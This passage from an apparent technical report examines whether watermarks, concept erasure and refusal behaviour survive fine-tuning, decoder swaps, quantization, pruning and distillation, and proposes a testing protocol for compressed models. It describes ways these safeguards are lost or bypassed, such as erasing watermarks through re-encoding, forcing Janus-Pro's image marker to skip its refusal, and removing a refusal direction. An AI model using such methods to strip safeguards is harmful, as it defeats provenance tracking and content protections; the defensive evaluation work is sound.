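Fine-tuning is a greater threat to the watermark because it can change the behaviour that carries it. Training on ordinary text directly rewards the model for writing without the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the effect depends on the type of text. After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the detector still recognized the KGW watermark in 75 percent of general passages, compared with 35 percent after training on web text.

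More watermark training made the signal more durable in GPT-2, a smaller language model. Gloaguen and colleagues trained two versions to imitate KGW-watermarked text, one on 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector recognized 91 percent of passages from the first and 66 percent from the second. After fine-tuning on web text, the figures were 84 and 73 percent. The extra training did not make the watermark permanent, and doing the same for a large model would be expensive.

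### Which students inherit a watermark?

A student can learn a watermark if its training targets contain one. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*. They trained a small network to hide a 64-bit message in latents, used it to mark a set of training latents, and continued training an existing diffusion model on them for 100,000 steps. The model then produced marked latents without the small network. They also trained a decoder to turn unmarked latents into marked pictures.

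The table compares the small network, used as the teacher, with the two models distilled from it. The average covers images after brightness changes, cropping, rotation, JPEG compression and other edits.

| Source of the watermark | Bit accuracy, unedited | Bit accuracy, average | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network (teacher) | 99.8% | 95.2% | 11.4 |
| Diffusion model | 99.5% | 94.8% | 10.9 |
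| Decoder | 100.0% | 96.8% | 11.5 |

Both models learned the watermark almost perfectly, and the diffusion model's images had a slightly better FID than the teacher's. But "distillation" here means transferring a watermark into a full-size model, without shrinking the model or reducing its number of steps. The results show that a generator can learn a watermark from watermarked examples, but not that ordinary few-step distillation will preserve one.

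The kind of signal also affects whether a model learns a watermark. When Rebuffi and colleagues tried to teach the decoder a watermark that another network had added to the pixels, bit accuracy was 51 percent, no better than guessing. They suggest that pixel watermarks consist of very fine detail that the decoder can't easily reproduce. Adding a strong loss for the message itself raised average bit accuracy to 93 percent, but FID worsened from 10.8 to 17.1. A student that learns only to copy marked pictures may copy everything people notice and still miss a fine pixel signal.

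Fei and colleagues tested a more ordinary kind of copying by training student models on inputs and outputs collected from a watermarked CycleGAN, which turns photographs into paintings in Monet's style. With a loss that compares pixels, the students kept 79 percent bit accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72 or 73 percent when they added an adversarial loss, which rewards pictures that a second network classifies as real. Real pictures have no watermark, so this loss may have trained the students to remove part of the signal.

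For their 100-bit message and a threshold of 74 matches, the earlier calculation gives a detection rate of about 92 percent at 79 percent bit accuracy and about 39 percent at 72 percent. The choice of training loss could determine whether the watermark is still detectable in a student's images. Adversarial distillation, the method behind SD3.5 Turbo, might weaken a watermark in the same way, although the evidence comes from a much older kind of model.

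Whether a few-step student keeps its teacher's watermark should also depend on where the mark is. If the student uses the teacher's marked decoder, it should keep the mark without having to learn it, since the decoder will mark the student's latents too. If the mark is in the teacher's denoiser, the student has to learn it in training. Rebuffi and colleagues found that their diffusion model's mark grew stronger during denoising, and that using the marked model for only the last few steps was enough for high accuracy. A student that compresses the whole process into one to four steps has to learn this late change together with the rest of the image.

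Ownership marks in a model's weights do not pass to a student trained from random starting weights. Nagai and colleagues trained such a student, with the same architecture as their marked classifier, to match that classifier's predictions. The student's error rate was 8.40 percent, close to the teacher's 8.05, but its weights were different and 54 percent of its watermark bits were wrong. A student that starts from the teacher's weights, as many few-step models do, has a better chance of keeping the mark. In Nagai and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning a marked network caused no bit errors.

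Later training can also erase an output watermark that the model has learned. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked diffusion model through an adapter on 50 unmarked pictures of one kind of object. After 2,500 steps, bit accuracy had fallen to 82 percent at a learning rate of 0.00001 and to 70 percent at 0.0001. Keeping false positives below one in a million requires 51 correct bits in a 64-bit message. The model would average about 52 at the lower rate and 45 at the higher rate, so the lower rate left the watermark barely detectable and the higher rate largely destroyed it. Retraining after pruning could do similar damage unless the training targets come from a watermarked model.

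### Faster decoders and samplers

People sometimes replace the decoder with a smaller one to generate images faster. If the old decoder added the watermark, replacing it removes the watermark completely, even if the watermark had survived quantization. Fernandez and colleagues tested something similar by passing marked pictures through the original, unmarked autoencoder, which compressed each one to a latent and decoded it again. This erased the watermark while keeping PSNR above 29 decibels, so the pictures remained close to the originals.

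A watermark added before the decoding step can survive a change of decoder. *Watermarking Visual Concepts for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes ConceptWM, which ties a watermark to a chosen visual concept and does not need a special decoder. Bit accuracy was 90.1 percent with the decoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 93.9 percent with the one from version 2.1. This small difference matters because detection drops quickly once bit accuracy falls below 90 percent.

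Changing the sampler or the number of steps had little effect on the same watermark. Accuracy ranged from 92.2 to 94.7 percent across four samplers, and it was 91.7 percent with 25 steps and 93.6 percent with either 50 or 100. Image size mattered much more, with accuracy at 93.3 percent for 512 by 512 pixels but 81.2 percent for 768 by 768. Shi and colleagues also varied the number of steps, and their denoiser watermark stayed above 98 percent accuracy between 10 and 30 steps. Neither test covers the one to four steps of a distilled model.

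Marks in the starting noise depend much more on the sampler. According to Feng and colleagues, Tree-Ring requires a deterministic sampler, one that always turns the same noise into the same picture, because the detector has to retrace the path from the picture back to the noise. Some fast samplers add new noise between steps, which should make the starting pattern harder to recover. A quantized denoiser keeps the path deterministic but shifts it slightly, so the detector would probably recover a less exact copy of the pattern. A developer could test both predictions by generating pictures with the compressed model and running the detector twice, once with the original denoiser and once with the compressed one.

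Rebuffi and colleagues recommend putting the watermark in the generator when an unmarked decoder is already public, and in the decoder when people are likely to fine-tune the generator. For an open model, both may be true. Two watermarks could cover both cases, but they can interfere with each other. When Rebuffi and colleagues added a second watermark to pictures their watermarked diffusion model had generated, the first watermark's accuracy fell by about 1 point on unedited pictures and by more than 20 points on pictures they had cropped, darkened and saved as JPEGs.

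## Refusal in compressed models

Few open image models refuse requests, so few have refusals that compression could weaken. A search of a large preprint archive in December 2026 found no test of refusal in a compressed model that both writes text and generates images, though the search could have missed one. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots and from models that answer questions about pictures. Quantizing chatbots to 4 bits often left their overall refusal rate about the same, but some quantized versions lost most of their refusals even though their answers still scored well on quality.

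### How an image model could refuse

A unified model can decline a request for a picture because it can write text as well as generate images, whereas an ordinary diffusion model can only output a picture. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro generates both text and images by predicting one token at a time. Some tokens stand for pieces of words and others for pieces of a picture, and a special marker begins an image. When someone asks for a picture, the model can either produce that marker and start the image or write a refusal. Compression can change which it does because it changes the probabilities of the first few tokens.

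Some unified models cannot decline to output an image. Harmon's generation mechanism, for example, always produces one, so *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) excluded Harmon from its refusal experiment.

An online service can also block a request with filters around the model. The user then gets an error message or nothing at all, even if the model itself would have drawn the picture.

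### Open and commercial models today

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separated refusals by the model from blocks by the surrounding system. It tested 12 open image generators and two commercial systems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, with requests built from 781 descriptions of unsafe pictures. The paper reports that the open models generated an output whether or not the request was safe. For plain text prompts, 43 to 73 percent of the open models' results were harmful, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5 and 44 percent for Gemini 2.5.

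Lee and colleagues measured refusal rates only for the commercial systems, but their risk scores allow a rough check on the open ones. A refusal scores 0, a harmless output 1 and a harmful output 2 or 3. If a share $a$ of the results is harmful and the average score is $R$, the share of refusals $r$ must satisfy

$$1 + a - R \;\le\; r \;\le\; 1 + 2a - R$$

The estimated refusal rate is between 48 and 75 percent for GPT-5 and between 0 and 29 percent for Janus-Pro. The Janus-Pro range is consistent with no refusals but doesn't prove that the model never refuses.

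In the commercial systems, all refusals of image requests came from the surrounding system, not the image model. Lee and colleagues suggest that extra filters may be the reason. For text requests, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini's came from the system. If the open models never refused image requests, as the study reports, they had no refusal behavior that compression could weaken.

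Refusal may also weaken before compression, while a developer is building a unified model. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) found that unified models often responded less safely than the language models they were built from, even on text-only tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that a unified model refuses as reliably as the original language model.

### Teaching Janus-Pro to refuse

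Aerni and colleagues showed that developers can train refusal into a unified model, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. They first used 50 photographs to teach Janus-Pro that "secondary balance units", a phrase almost absent from the web, meant feet. They then trained it on 110 requests for pictures of feet, each paired with a fixed refusal, and 110 ordinary prompts, each paired with an agreement and the marker that begins an image.

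Three runs of the same training produced three models, each tested with 1,024 requests for each wording. On average, the models refused 89 percent of requests with the plain word but only 24 percent of those with the rare phrase. They never refused the safe prompts. Two of the three models never refused the rare phrase, so the third must have refused about 72 percent of the requests that used it. The refusal training had mostly taught the models to recognize particular words, although the training prompts included deliberate misspellings.

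Anyone who has the weights can also bypass the refusal. In Janus-Pro's standard image mode, the software inserts the start-of-image marker itself, so the model cannot output a refusal instead. Aerni and colleagues found that the trained models still drew feet in this mode.

Nobody appears to have compressed these models, but the training settings allow a rough prediction. The refusal training took about 56 steps, with a learning rate that rose to 0.00003 and then fell. By the rule of thumb used earlier for ESD, few weights would move by more than about 0.0008, the size of the edit in the earlier rounding example. The refusal should therefore survive quantization to 8 bits, but it is less certain to survive at 4 bits.

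The effect on refusal also depends on how strongly the model favours it. Suppose a model chooses between one word that begins a refusal and one that begins an agreement. If $m$ is the difference between their logits, the probability of refusal is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A refusal rate of 89 percent corresponds to an $m$ of about 2.1. Lowering $m$ by 1 through compression would reduce the rate to 75 percent, and raising it by 1 would increase the rate to 96 percent. If the software always picks the more probable word, the outcome changes only when $m$ crosses zero. Compression should therefore mostly affect borderline prompts, and could turn refusals into agreements or the reverse.

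### Quantized chatbots that still refuse

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with 313 forbidden requests. A simple program identified refusals from the opening words of each answer, and a separate model graded how harmful the answer was.

| Model | Refusals, 16 bits | Refusals, 8 bits | Refusals, 4 bits | Harmful answers, 16 bits | Harmful answers, 4 bits |
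|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.3% | 35.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 18.8% |

All four models refused slightly more often at 4 bits than at 16, and none gave more harmful answers. The largest rise in refusals was 11 prompts out of 313, so chance could explain it. On 320 harmless prompts with alarming wording, refusals at 4 bits rose by 0.3 percentage points for Gemma and fell slightly for the other three, so the models did not simply become more likely to refuse everything.

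The total number of refusals can stay the same even when individual answers change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to six chatbots before and after compression. They report how many outcomes changed and how many of those changes were lost refusals. The rest were refusals gained. The table shows refusals lost and gained for NF4 quantization and for pruning, which set the smallest 10 or 20 percent of the weights to zero.

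| Model | 4 bits, lost | 4 bits, gained | 10% pruned, lost | 10% pruned, gained | 20% pruned, lost | 20% pruned, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

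Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically degrades safety, but they count only the lost refusals. Across the six models, 4-bit quantization removed 34 refusals and added 46. Pruning 10 percent of the weights removed 28 and added 35, and pruning 20 percent removed 44 and added 40. At 8 bits, the number of refusals rose in three models, fell in two and stayed the same in one. These results fit the prediction that compression mainly changes borderline decisions, in both directions.

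The lost refusals still matter, because the original model declined those requests and the compressed model did not. But the counts are rough, because the detector treated any answer containing a word such as "illegal", "dangerous" or "harmful" as a refusal. It would also count helpful answers that included a warning, and some of the apparent gains may be answers of this kind.

### Quantized chatbots that stop refusing

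*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses. It covers 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine versions, the refusal rate fell by more than 10 percentage points while answer quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used the 4-bit formats AWQ or GPTQ. The quality score in the table, BERTScore, measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning.

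| Model and format | Change in refusals (points) | Change in quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | −68.2 | +8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | −61.8 | +8.3 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | −55.5 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −22.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −15.9 | −1.5 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −12.3 | −0.3 |

These changes are too large to be chance. Every change in refusals is a multiple of 1/220, which suggests that each version was tested on about 220 prompts. Even the smallest loss in the table would then be about 27 fewer refusals. Kadadekar used one language model to judge the answers and a second to check 11,470 of the judgments. The two agreed on 90 percent of those, and switching judges did not remove any of the serious cases.

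Measured refusal rates can depend heavily on the judge, however. For one 4-bit version of Mistral 7B, a keyword rule and the language-model judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. This is another reason to treat the keyword-based counts of Li and colleagues with caution.

Using 4 bits does not by itself cause the collapse. With Q4_K_M, a GGUF format of roughly 4 bits, and with the larger GGUF formats, the judged refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in all six models. The biggest change was 8 points at about 3 bits and 16 points at about 2 bits, compared with more than 50 points with AWQ and GPTQ.

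The comparison between formats may exaggerate the effect of rounding. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files with different software from the AWQ and GPTQ files but compared all of them with a single baseline for each model. Two programs can format the same conversation differently before passing it to the model, and chatbots are sensitive to formatting. The 8-point gain in quality for Llama 3.2 1B suggests that something besides rounding changed, since rounding would not normally improve answers that much. Running the unquantized and quantized weights in the same software, with identical formatting, would show how much of the loss comes from compression.

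Users run the quantized weights and the software together, so the cause makes little difference to them, but a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether the weights or the software caused it.

### Pruning that protects refusal

In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tried to keep pruning from removing the parts of a model that refusal depends on. They used dynamic pruning, which chooses what to skip for each batch of prompts. This saves computation, but the full set of weights has to stay available.

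Their method first records how active each channel (one of the numbers passed between layers) is on harmful and on harmless prompts. When new prompts arrive, it compares their activity pattern $p$ with the two recorded patterns, $q_{\text{harmful}}$ and $q_{\text{harmless}}$. The extra protection switches on when

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q_{\text{harmless}}) - D(p\,\Vert\,q_{\text{harmful}}) \;\ge\; \tau$$

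$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are, and $\tau$ is a threshold. (The published formula reverses the two terms, which contradicts the paper's description.) Once the protection is on, the method reserves space for the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30 percent of all channels. It fills the remaining space with the channels that matter most for ordinary performance.

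Patel and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 12B with adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. At 30 percent pruning, Llama 2 refused 57 percent of the time with the protection, 38 percent with ordinary dynamic pruning and 32 percent with random pruning. The protection also helped the other two models, though Gemma's refusal rate was only 13 percent higher than with ordinary dynamic pruning.

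The protection only partly preserved the original behaviour. With 30 percent pruning, Llama 2's decisions about which prompts to refuse matched the unpruned model's 74 percent of the time with the protection and 62 percent without it. At 15 percent pruning, the figures were 81 and 70 percent. Patel and colleagues do not say how many prompts they tested, and some figures in their text differ from those in their table, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

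### Models that interpret pictures

Researchers have also tested refusal in compressed vision-language models, which take pictures as input but answer only in text. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6 13B on 420 harmful requests. The harmful part was in the text in 226 requests, in the picture in 150, and in writing inside the picture in 44. A language model sorted the answers into coherent refusals, incoherent text and harmful compliance. For pruning, they used the Wanda rule.

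| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent text | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 4 bits (NF4) | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |
| 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% pruned | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Quantization reduced refusals by about 5 percentage points, or about 21 prompts. Pruning reduced them steadily at first, then sharply as the share of weights removed rose from 30 to 50 percent. The most damaged model, with half its weights removed, complied with the fewest harmful requests only because more than a fifth of its answers no longer made sense, so counting harmful answers alone would make it look the safest.

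The original model complied with most of the harmful requests, so the results may not apply to a vision-language model with more thorough safety training.

### Does refusal depend on a few weights?

Compressed models may lose refusals because refusal depends on a small part of the network. Patel and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing as little as 3 percent of a model's weights compromised its safety. Pruning methods usually protect the weights that matter for ordinary text, so they could accidentally remove the ones that refusal depends on.

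However, such damage probably requires removing particular weights. Li and colleagues removed more than three times as many weights by pruning the smallest 10 percent, yet total refusals rose slightly. The weights that refusal depends on are evidently not concentrated among the very smallest.

Elluru and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in LLaVA. They replaced the activity of one component at a time to see which most affected the choice between refusal words and agreement words. They then pruned half the weights in the 30 components with the largest effect. The model still refused 32.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the 32.6 percent average for random sets of components. The projector, which passes visual information to the language model, had the largest effect of any component when its activity was replaced. But pruning only the projector left refusals at 35.8 percent,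 higher than in any other test of this kind. A component can therefore influence refusal even if pruning does not easily damage it.

Kadadekar also looked for a small group of vulnerable neurons. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. But this was equally true of versions that kept refusing, so it can't explain why some versions stopped refusing.

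### Does it depend on one internal direction?

Another explanation treats refusal as a direction in the model's internal states. Researchers usually find this direction by averaging the states for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then subtracting:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing this direction can stop a model from refusing. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 4B with the direction already removed. It refused none of the 313 forbidden requests and gave harmful answers to 90.4 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the ordinary model.

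Quantization does not seem to destroy the refusal direction, though. In Kadadekar's tests, the direction in every AWQ and GPTQ version had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original (a rotation of less than 15 degrees), even in versions that had lost most of their refusals. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a harmful prompt could still push the internal state less far along the direction than before. A later layer could also respond differently to the direction. Kadadekar suggests measuring the strength of the signal next.

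A model can also detect danger in a request without refusing it. To measure this detection, Prosvirnin and colleagues examined which words a model's internal state favored just before it answered. Their score is the chance that a forbidden request brings up more danger-related words than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Qwen3 1.7B was quantized from 16 bits to 4, its score fell from 0.895 to 0.854, although the model refused slightly more often.

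The version of Qwen3 4B without the refusal direction changed the other way at 4 bits. Its recognition score rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and its share of harmful answers fell from 90.4 to 87.5 percent, though it still never refused. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly undid the edit that had removed the direction. Rounding can also undo unlearning, but this edit had removed a safeguard, so partly undoing it would make the model slightly safer.

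The direction is also clearer in some models than in others. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found that refusal depended on related internal activity in all three vision-language models it examined. This activity clearly separated refusals from ordinary answers in Qwen3-VL, but the two overlapped heavily in Phi-3-Vision. A method that protects one direction during compression might therefore work well in Qwen3-VL and poorly in Phi-3-Vision.

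### How far this applies to image generation

Neither explanation applies to ordinary diffusion models, because they don't refuse prompts in the first place. Even if the text encoder is a chatbot with a refusal direction, the denoiser isn't trained to stop when the encoder's output indicates a harmful prompt.

The language-model results should apply best to unified models like Janus-Pro, which decide whether to refuse before they draw anything, using the same kind of next-token prediction as a chatbot. If their training resembles that of Aerni and colleagues, their refusals will probably be more fragile than a chatbot's, because they are learned from only a few hundred examples in a short round of fine-tuning. The first decisions to change after compression should be those on requests with unusual wording. In the Janus-Pro experiment, the one model that sometimes refused the rare phrase did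 so with an $m$ of only about 0.9, so a fairly small shift could reverse its decision.

An image model also has less chance to correct a wrong decision. A chatbot can start to answer a harmful request, then stop and refuse. But once Janus-Pro begins an image, its software generates a fixed number of image tokens, so the model can't stop halfway to refuse.

In some systems, a separate language model reads the request and then calls an image model. Compressing the language model could change its refusals, as in any other chatbot, while compressing the image model would not affect them. But anyone who can download the image model can run it without the language model. Refusal therefore offers the most protection in a hosted service, where the company controls the software and users can't bypass the language model.

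## Testing compressed versions before release

A developer can check whether a safeguard survives compression by comparing the original and protected models, each at full precision and after compression. All four versions generate pictures from the same prompts and the same starting noise, and a detector counts the unsafe ones. The original model is included so that the developer can tell a weaker safeguard from a general change in what the model draws. Unless a source is named, the calculations and limits in this section are this report's own proposals.

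### The four-model comparison

Let $r_O$ and $r_P$ be the unsafe-generation rates of the original and protected models at full precision, and $r'_O$ and $r'_P$ the rates of their compressed versions. Recovery is the relative reduction that the safeguard loses through compression:

$$\text{recovery} = \Big(1-\frac{r_P}{r_O}\Big) - \Big(1-\frac{r'_P}{r'_O}\Big)$$

For example, ESD removed 66 percent of nudity from SD3.5 Large and 53 percent from its few-step student, a recovery of 13 points.

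The table shows why the compressed original matters. In this hypothetical example, the original model's rate at full precision is 40 percent and the protected model's is 5 percent, a relative reduction of 87.5 percent.

| Effect of compression | Compressed original | Compressed protected | Relative reduction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the safeguard | 40% | 8% | 80% | 7.5 points |
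| Makes all pictures more explicit | 64% | 8% | 87.5% | 0 points |
| Damages the model and weakens the safeguard | 10% | 5% | 50% | 37.5 points |

In the first two rows, the protected model's rate rises from 5 to 8 percent, and only testing the compressed original can show whether a weaker safeguard caused the rise. In the third row, the protected model's rate doesn't change, so testing the protected pair alone would miss the problem. The safeguard now removes only half of the unsafe pictures that the damaged model can still draw. If someone later repaired the model with more training, the rate could rise.

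The formula assumes that a general change multiplies both rates by the same factor. If compression instead adds 3 points to both rates, for example because the detector raises more false alarms, the rates become 43 and 8 percent. Recovery is then about 6 points even though the safeguard works as well as before. A developer should publish all four rates along with the recovery figure.

All four models should run in the same software with the same sampler, guidance scale and number of steps. Otherwise a change of software could explain part of the result, as it could in Kadadekar's comparison of quantized chatbots. Different programs can also turn the same seed into different noise, so it is safer to save the noise itself and load it each time.

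The control takes more compute when the developer erases a concept from the teacher before distillation, because the developer must also distil a second student in the same way from the original teacher. If the developer erases the concept from a finished student instead, the control already exists as the student before erasure.

### A protocol from unlearning research

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, set out a similar protocol for models that answer questions about pictures. They treat each quantization method as a separate test, because plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ differ in the values they allow and how they use sample data. For each test, they record the method, the number of weights that share a step size, the sample data and the number format for the calculations.

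They also keep the forgotten material out of the sample data, so quantization can't reintroduce it. Image tests should likewise use ordinary samples if they are meant to predict what happens when other people compress the model, since most of those people will use ordinary samples.

Chen and colleagues measure how much better the model answers questions about the forgotten material after quantization. They also report the change on matched questions about other material, and count an improvement as recovery only if answers to the matched questions did not change by a similar amount.

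A test of a compressed image model needs harmless prompts, which show whether the whole model has improved or deteriorated. It also needs a comparison with the original model, before the erasure, compressed the same way. Quantization might make a model draw more bare skin for reasons unrelated to the erasure, and pictures of dogs and bridges wouldn't reveal that.

In their results too, damage to a model could be mistaken for robustness. Gradient ascent scored 0.996 out of 1 for resistance to changes in the weights, the highest of ten unlearning methods, but 0.066 for general usefulness, compared with 0.421 for the model before unlearning.

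Chen and colleagues also tested the measures themselves, using models trained with and without the target knowledge. Classification accuracy scored 0.978 out of 1 for stability under quantization, but only 0.604 for telling the two kinds of model apart, where guessing would score 0.5. A measure can be stable because it barely responds to the target knowledge. A developer should therefore check that a detector separates pictures people have labelled safe from those they have labelled unsafe before relying on it.

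### Choosing prompts

The test needs prompts that the original model responds to. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) check three things before auditing an erased model. The original model must draw the concept when the prompt names it, and must not draw it when the prompt names a substitute, such as a dog in place of a cat. The erased model must not draw the concept when the prompt names it. These checks matter because even an original model can respond weakly. Their detector recognized Monet's style in only 47 percent of the original model's pictures.

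Choosing prompts this way can bias the result. If a developer keeps only the prompts and seeds for which the full-precision original drew something unsafe, then uses the same pictures to calculate its rate of unsafe output, that rate will always be 100 percent. The compressed original can only match that rate or fall below it. The developer should choose the prompts with one set of seeds and measure the rates with another.

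The test prompts should include explicit requests, indirect descriptions, misspellings and ordinary requests that sometimes produce unsafe pictures. Testers should search for adversarial prompts separately for each model, because a prompt tuned to the full-precision weights may fail on the compressed ones even if a slightly different prompt would work.

Users often try a prompt more than once, so developers should generate several images per prompt from each model. With five images per prompt, they can report both the share of images that are unsafe and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image. The share of images is better for comparing models, while the share of prompts is closer to what a persistent user would experience.

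### How many pictures?

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in the protected model's rate from 5 to 8 percent. With independent pictures, the number needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.05\times0.95 + 0.08\times0.92\big]}{(0.08-0.05)^2} \approx 1{,}060$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Detecting smaller changes takes far more pictures, and a rise from 5 to 6 percent would need more than 8,000 per model.

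Five pictures from one prompt provide less information than five from different prompts. In Ziv and Sharif's test of SD3.5 Large, NudeNet flagged 24.3 percent of single pictures. If the pictures had been independent, it would have flagged at least one of five for about 75 percent of prompts, but the actual figure was 52.4 percent. A rough statistical fit to these two numbers gives a correlation of about 0.36 between pictures from the same prompt. The sample must then be larger by a factor of

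$$1 + (5-1)\times 0.36 \approx 2.4$$

or about 2,600 pictures from 520 prompts. The correlation may be different in a protected model, so a small trial run should come first.

Pairing the pictures makes the test more sensitive. Suppose each protected model draws one picture for each of 1,000 prompts. After compression, 40 pictures turn from safe to unsafe and 15 from unsafe to safe. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed:

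$$\frac{(40-15)^2}{40+15} \approx 11.4$$

If compression had no net effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time and 11.4 less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the overall rates were 5.0 percent before compression and 7.5 percent after, a test that ignored the pairing would give a statistic of only 5.3, because it would treat differences between prompts as noise. Pairing helps most with quantization, which often leaves the picture recognizably the same. A few-step student may produce a quite different picture from the same noise, so most of the benefit then comes from using the same prompts.

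McNemar's test covers only the protected pair. The developer can get a margin of error for recovery by resampling the prompts, which means drawing 520 at random with replacement, recalculating all four rates from their pictures, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the margin of error. For the first row of the table above, with the equivalent of 1,060 independent pictures per model, it would run from about 2 to 13 points.

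### What averages hide

Compression can change many of a model's answers while its average score stays almost the same. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites two examples from quantized language models. Dutta and colleagues found that 5 to 13.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased, although overall bias scores changed by at most 1.6 percent.

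Rath and Maliakkal found the same pattern in pruned models. They used 12,148 questions about people that didn't include enough information to answer, so the right response was always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times. After the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights in Phi-3.5 mini, the share of stereotyped answers fell slightly, from 14.9 to 14.4 percent. But the pruned model gave at least one stereotyped answer to about 800 of the 10,393 questions for which the original had given none.

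Some of these 800 changes could be due to chance, since a model that rarely gives a stereotyped answer may give none in five tries and one in the next five. But chance would have a similar effect at every level of pruning, and the share of newly biased questions rose from 1.1 percent with 10 percent of the weights removed to 7.9 percent with half removed, so most of the changes came from pruning.

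General quality scores can stay nearly the same even when a model's average behavior changes a lot. Removing half of Mistral 7B's weights with the pruning method Wanda worsened perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by only 3.5 percent, but raised the share of stereotyped answers from 28 to 52 percent.

An image test should report how many prompts changed from safe to unsafe pictures and how many changed from unsafe to safe. If 40 prompts change each way, McNemar's statistic is zero, but the compressed model still produces unsafe pictures for 40 prompts that previously gave safe ones. The developer can estimate how many changes are due to chance by running the full-precision protected model again with new noise and counting the changes between its two runs.

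Testers also need to report results separately for each kind of content. If 50 of 1,000 prompts concern one kind of content and its unsafe rate rises from 2 to 20 percent, that increase alone raises the overall rate by less than 1 percentage point.

### Checking the detector and the pictures

If a detector catches a share $s$ of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, a true unsafe rate of $r$ produces a measured rate of

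$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 4 percent of safe ones. If the share of pictures it flags rises from 5 to 8 percent after compression, the true share of unsafe pictures has roughly quadrupled, from 1.2 to 4.7 percent. But if compression changes skin tones or textures so that the detector wrongly flags 7 percent of safe pictures instead of 4, the same rise means the true share has hardly changed.

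People should therefore label a sample of pictures from each of the four models without knowing which model generated them. In Shi and colleagues' audit of erased models, some pictures that the detector counted as recovered contained only textures or parts of the concept. Labellers could put such pictures in a middle category, because a partial return of the concept may be an early sign that the erasure is weakening.

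The sample must include pictures that the detector did not flag. If labellers find nothing unsafe among 200 of these, as many as 1.5 percent of all unflagged pictures could still be unsafe, which is a lot when the measured rate is 5 percent. Finding nothing unsafe among 1,000 would lower that limit to 0.3 percent.

The labellers can also check whether the compressed models still work. This check needs harmless prompts related to the erased concept as well as ordinary captions, because damage may be concentrated near that concept. For nudity, the harmless prompts should include people in everyday clothes or swimwear, classical statues, and medical drawings.

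### A quick check of the weights

Before generating any pictures, a developer can measure the bin-change fraction, as researchers have done for language models. This takes minutes and needs no detector. The measurement must use the same step sizes for both models, because if the edit changes the largest weight in a group, the step size changes too, and many unedited weights may round differently.

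Counting how many of an edit's weight changes round away can help decide which formats to test first, but it can't replace the test, since an edit can keep its effect even if most of its changes are lost. The count also doesn't work for distillation, because a student's weights don't correspond to the original's in a way that makes it meaningful.

### Which versions to test

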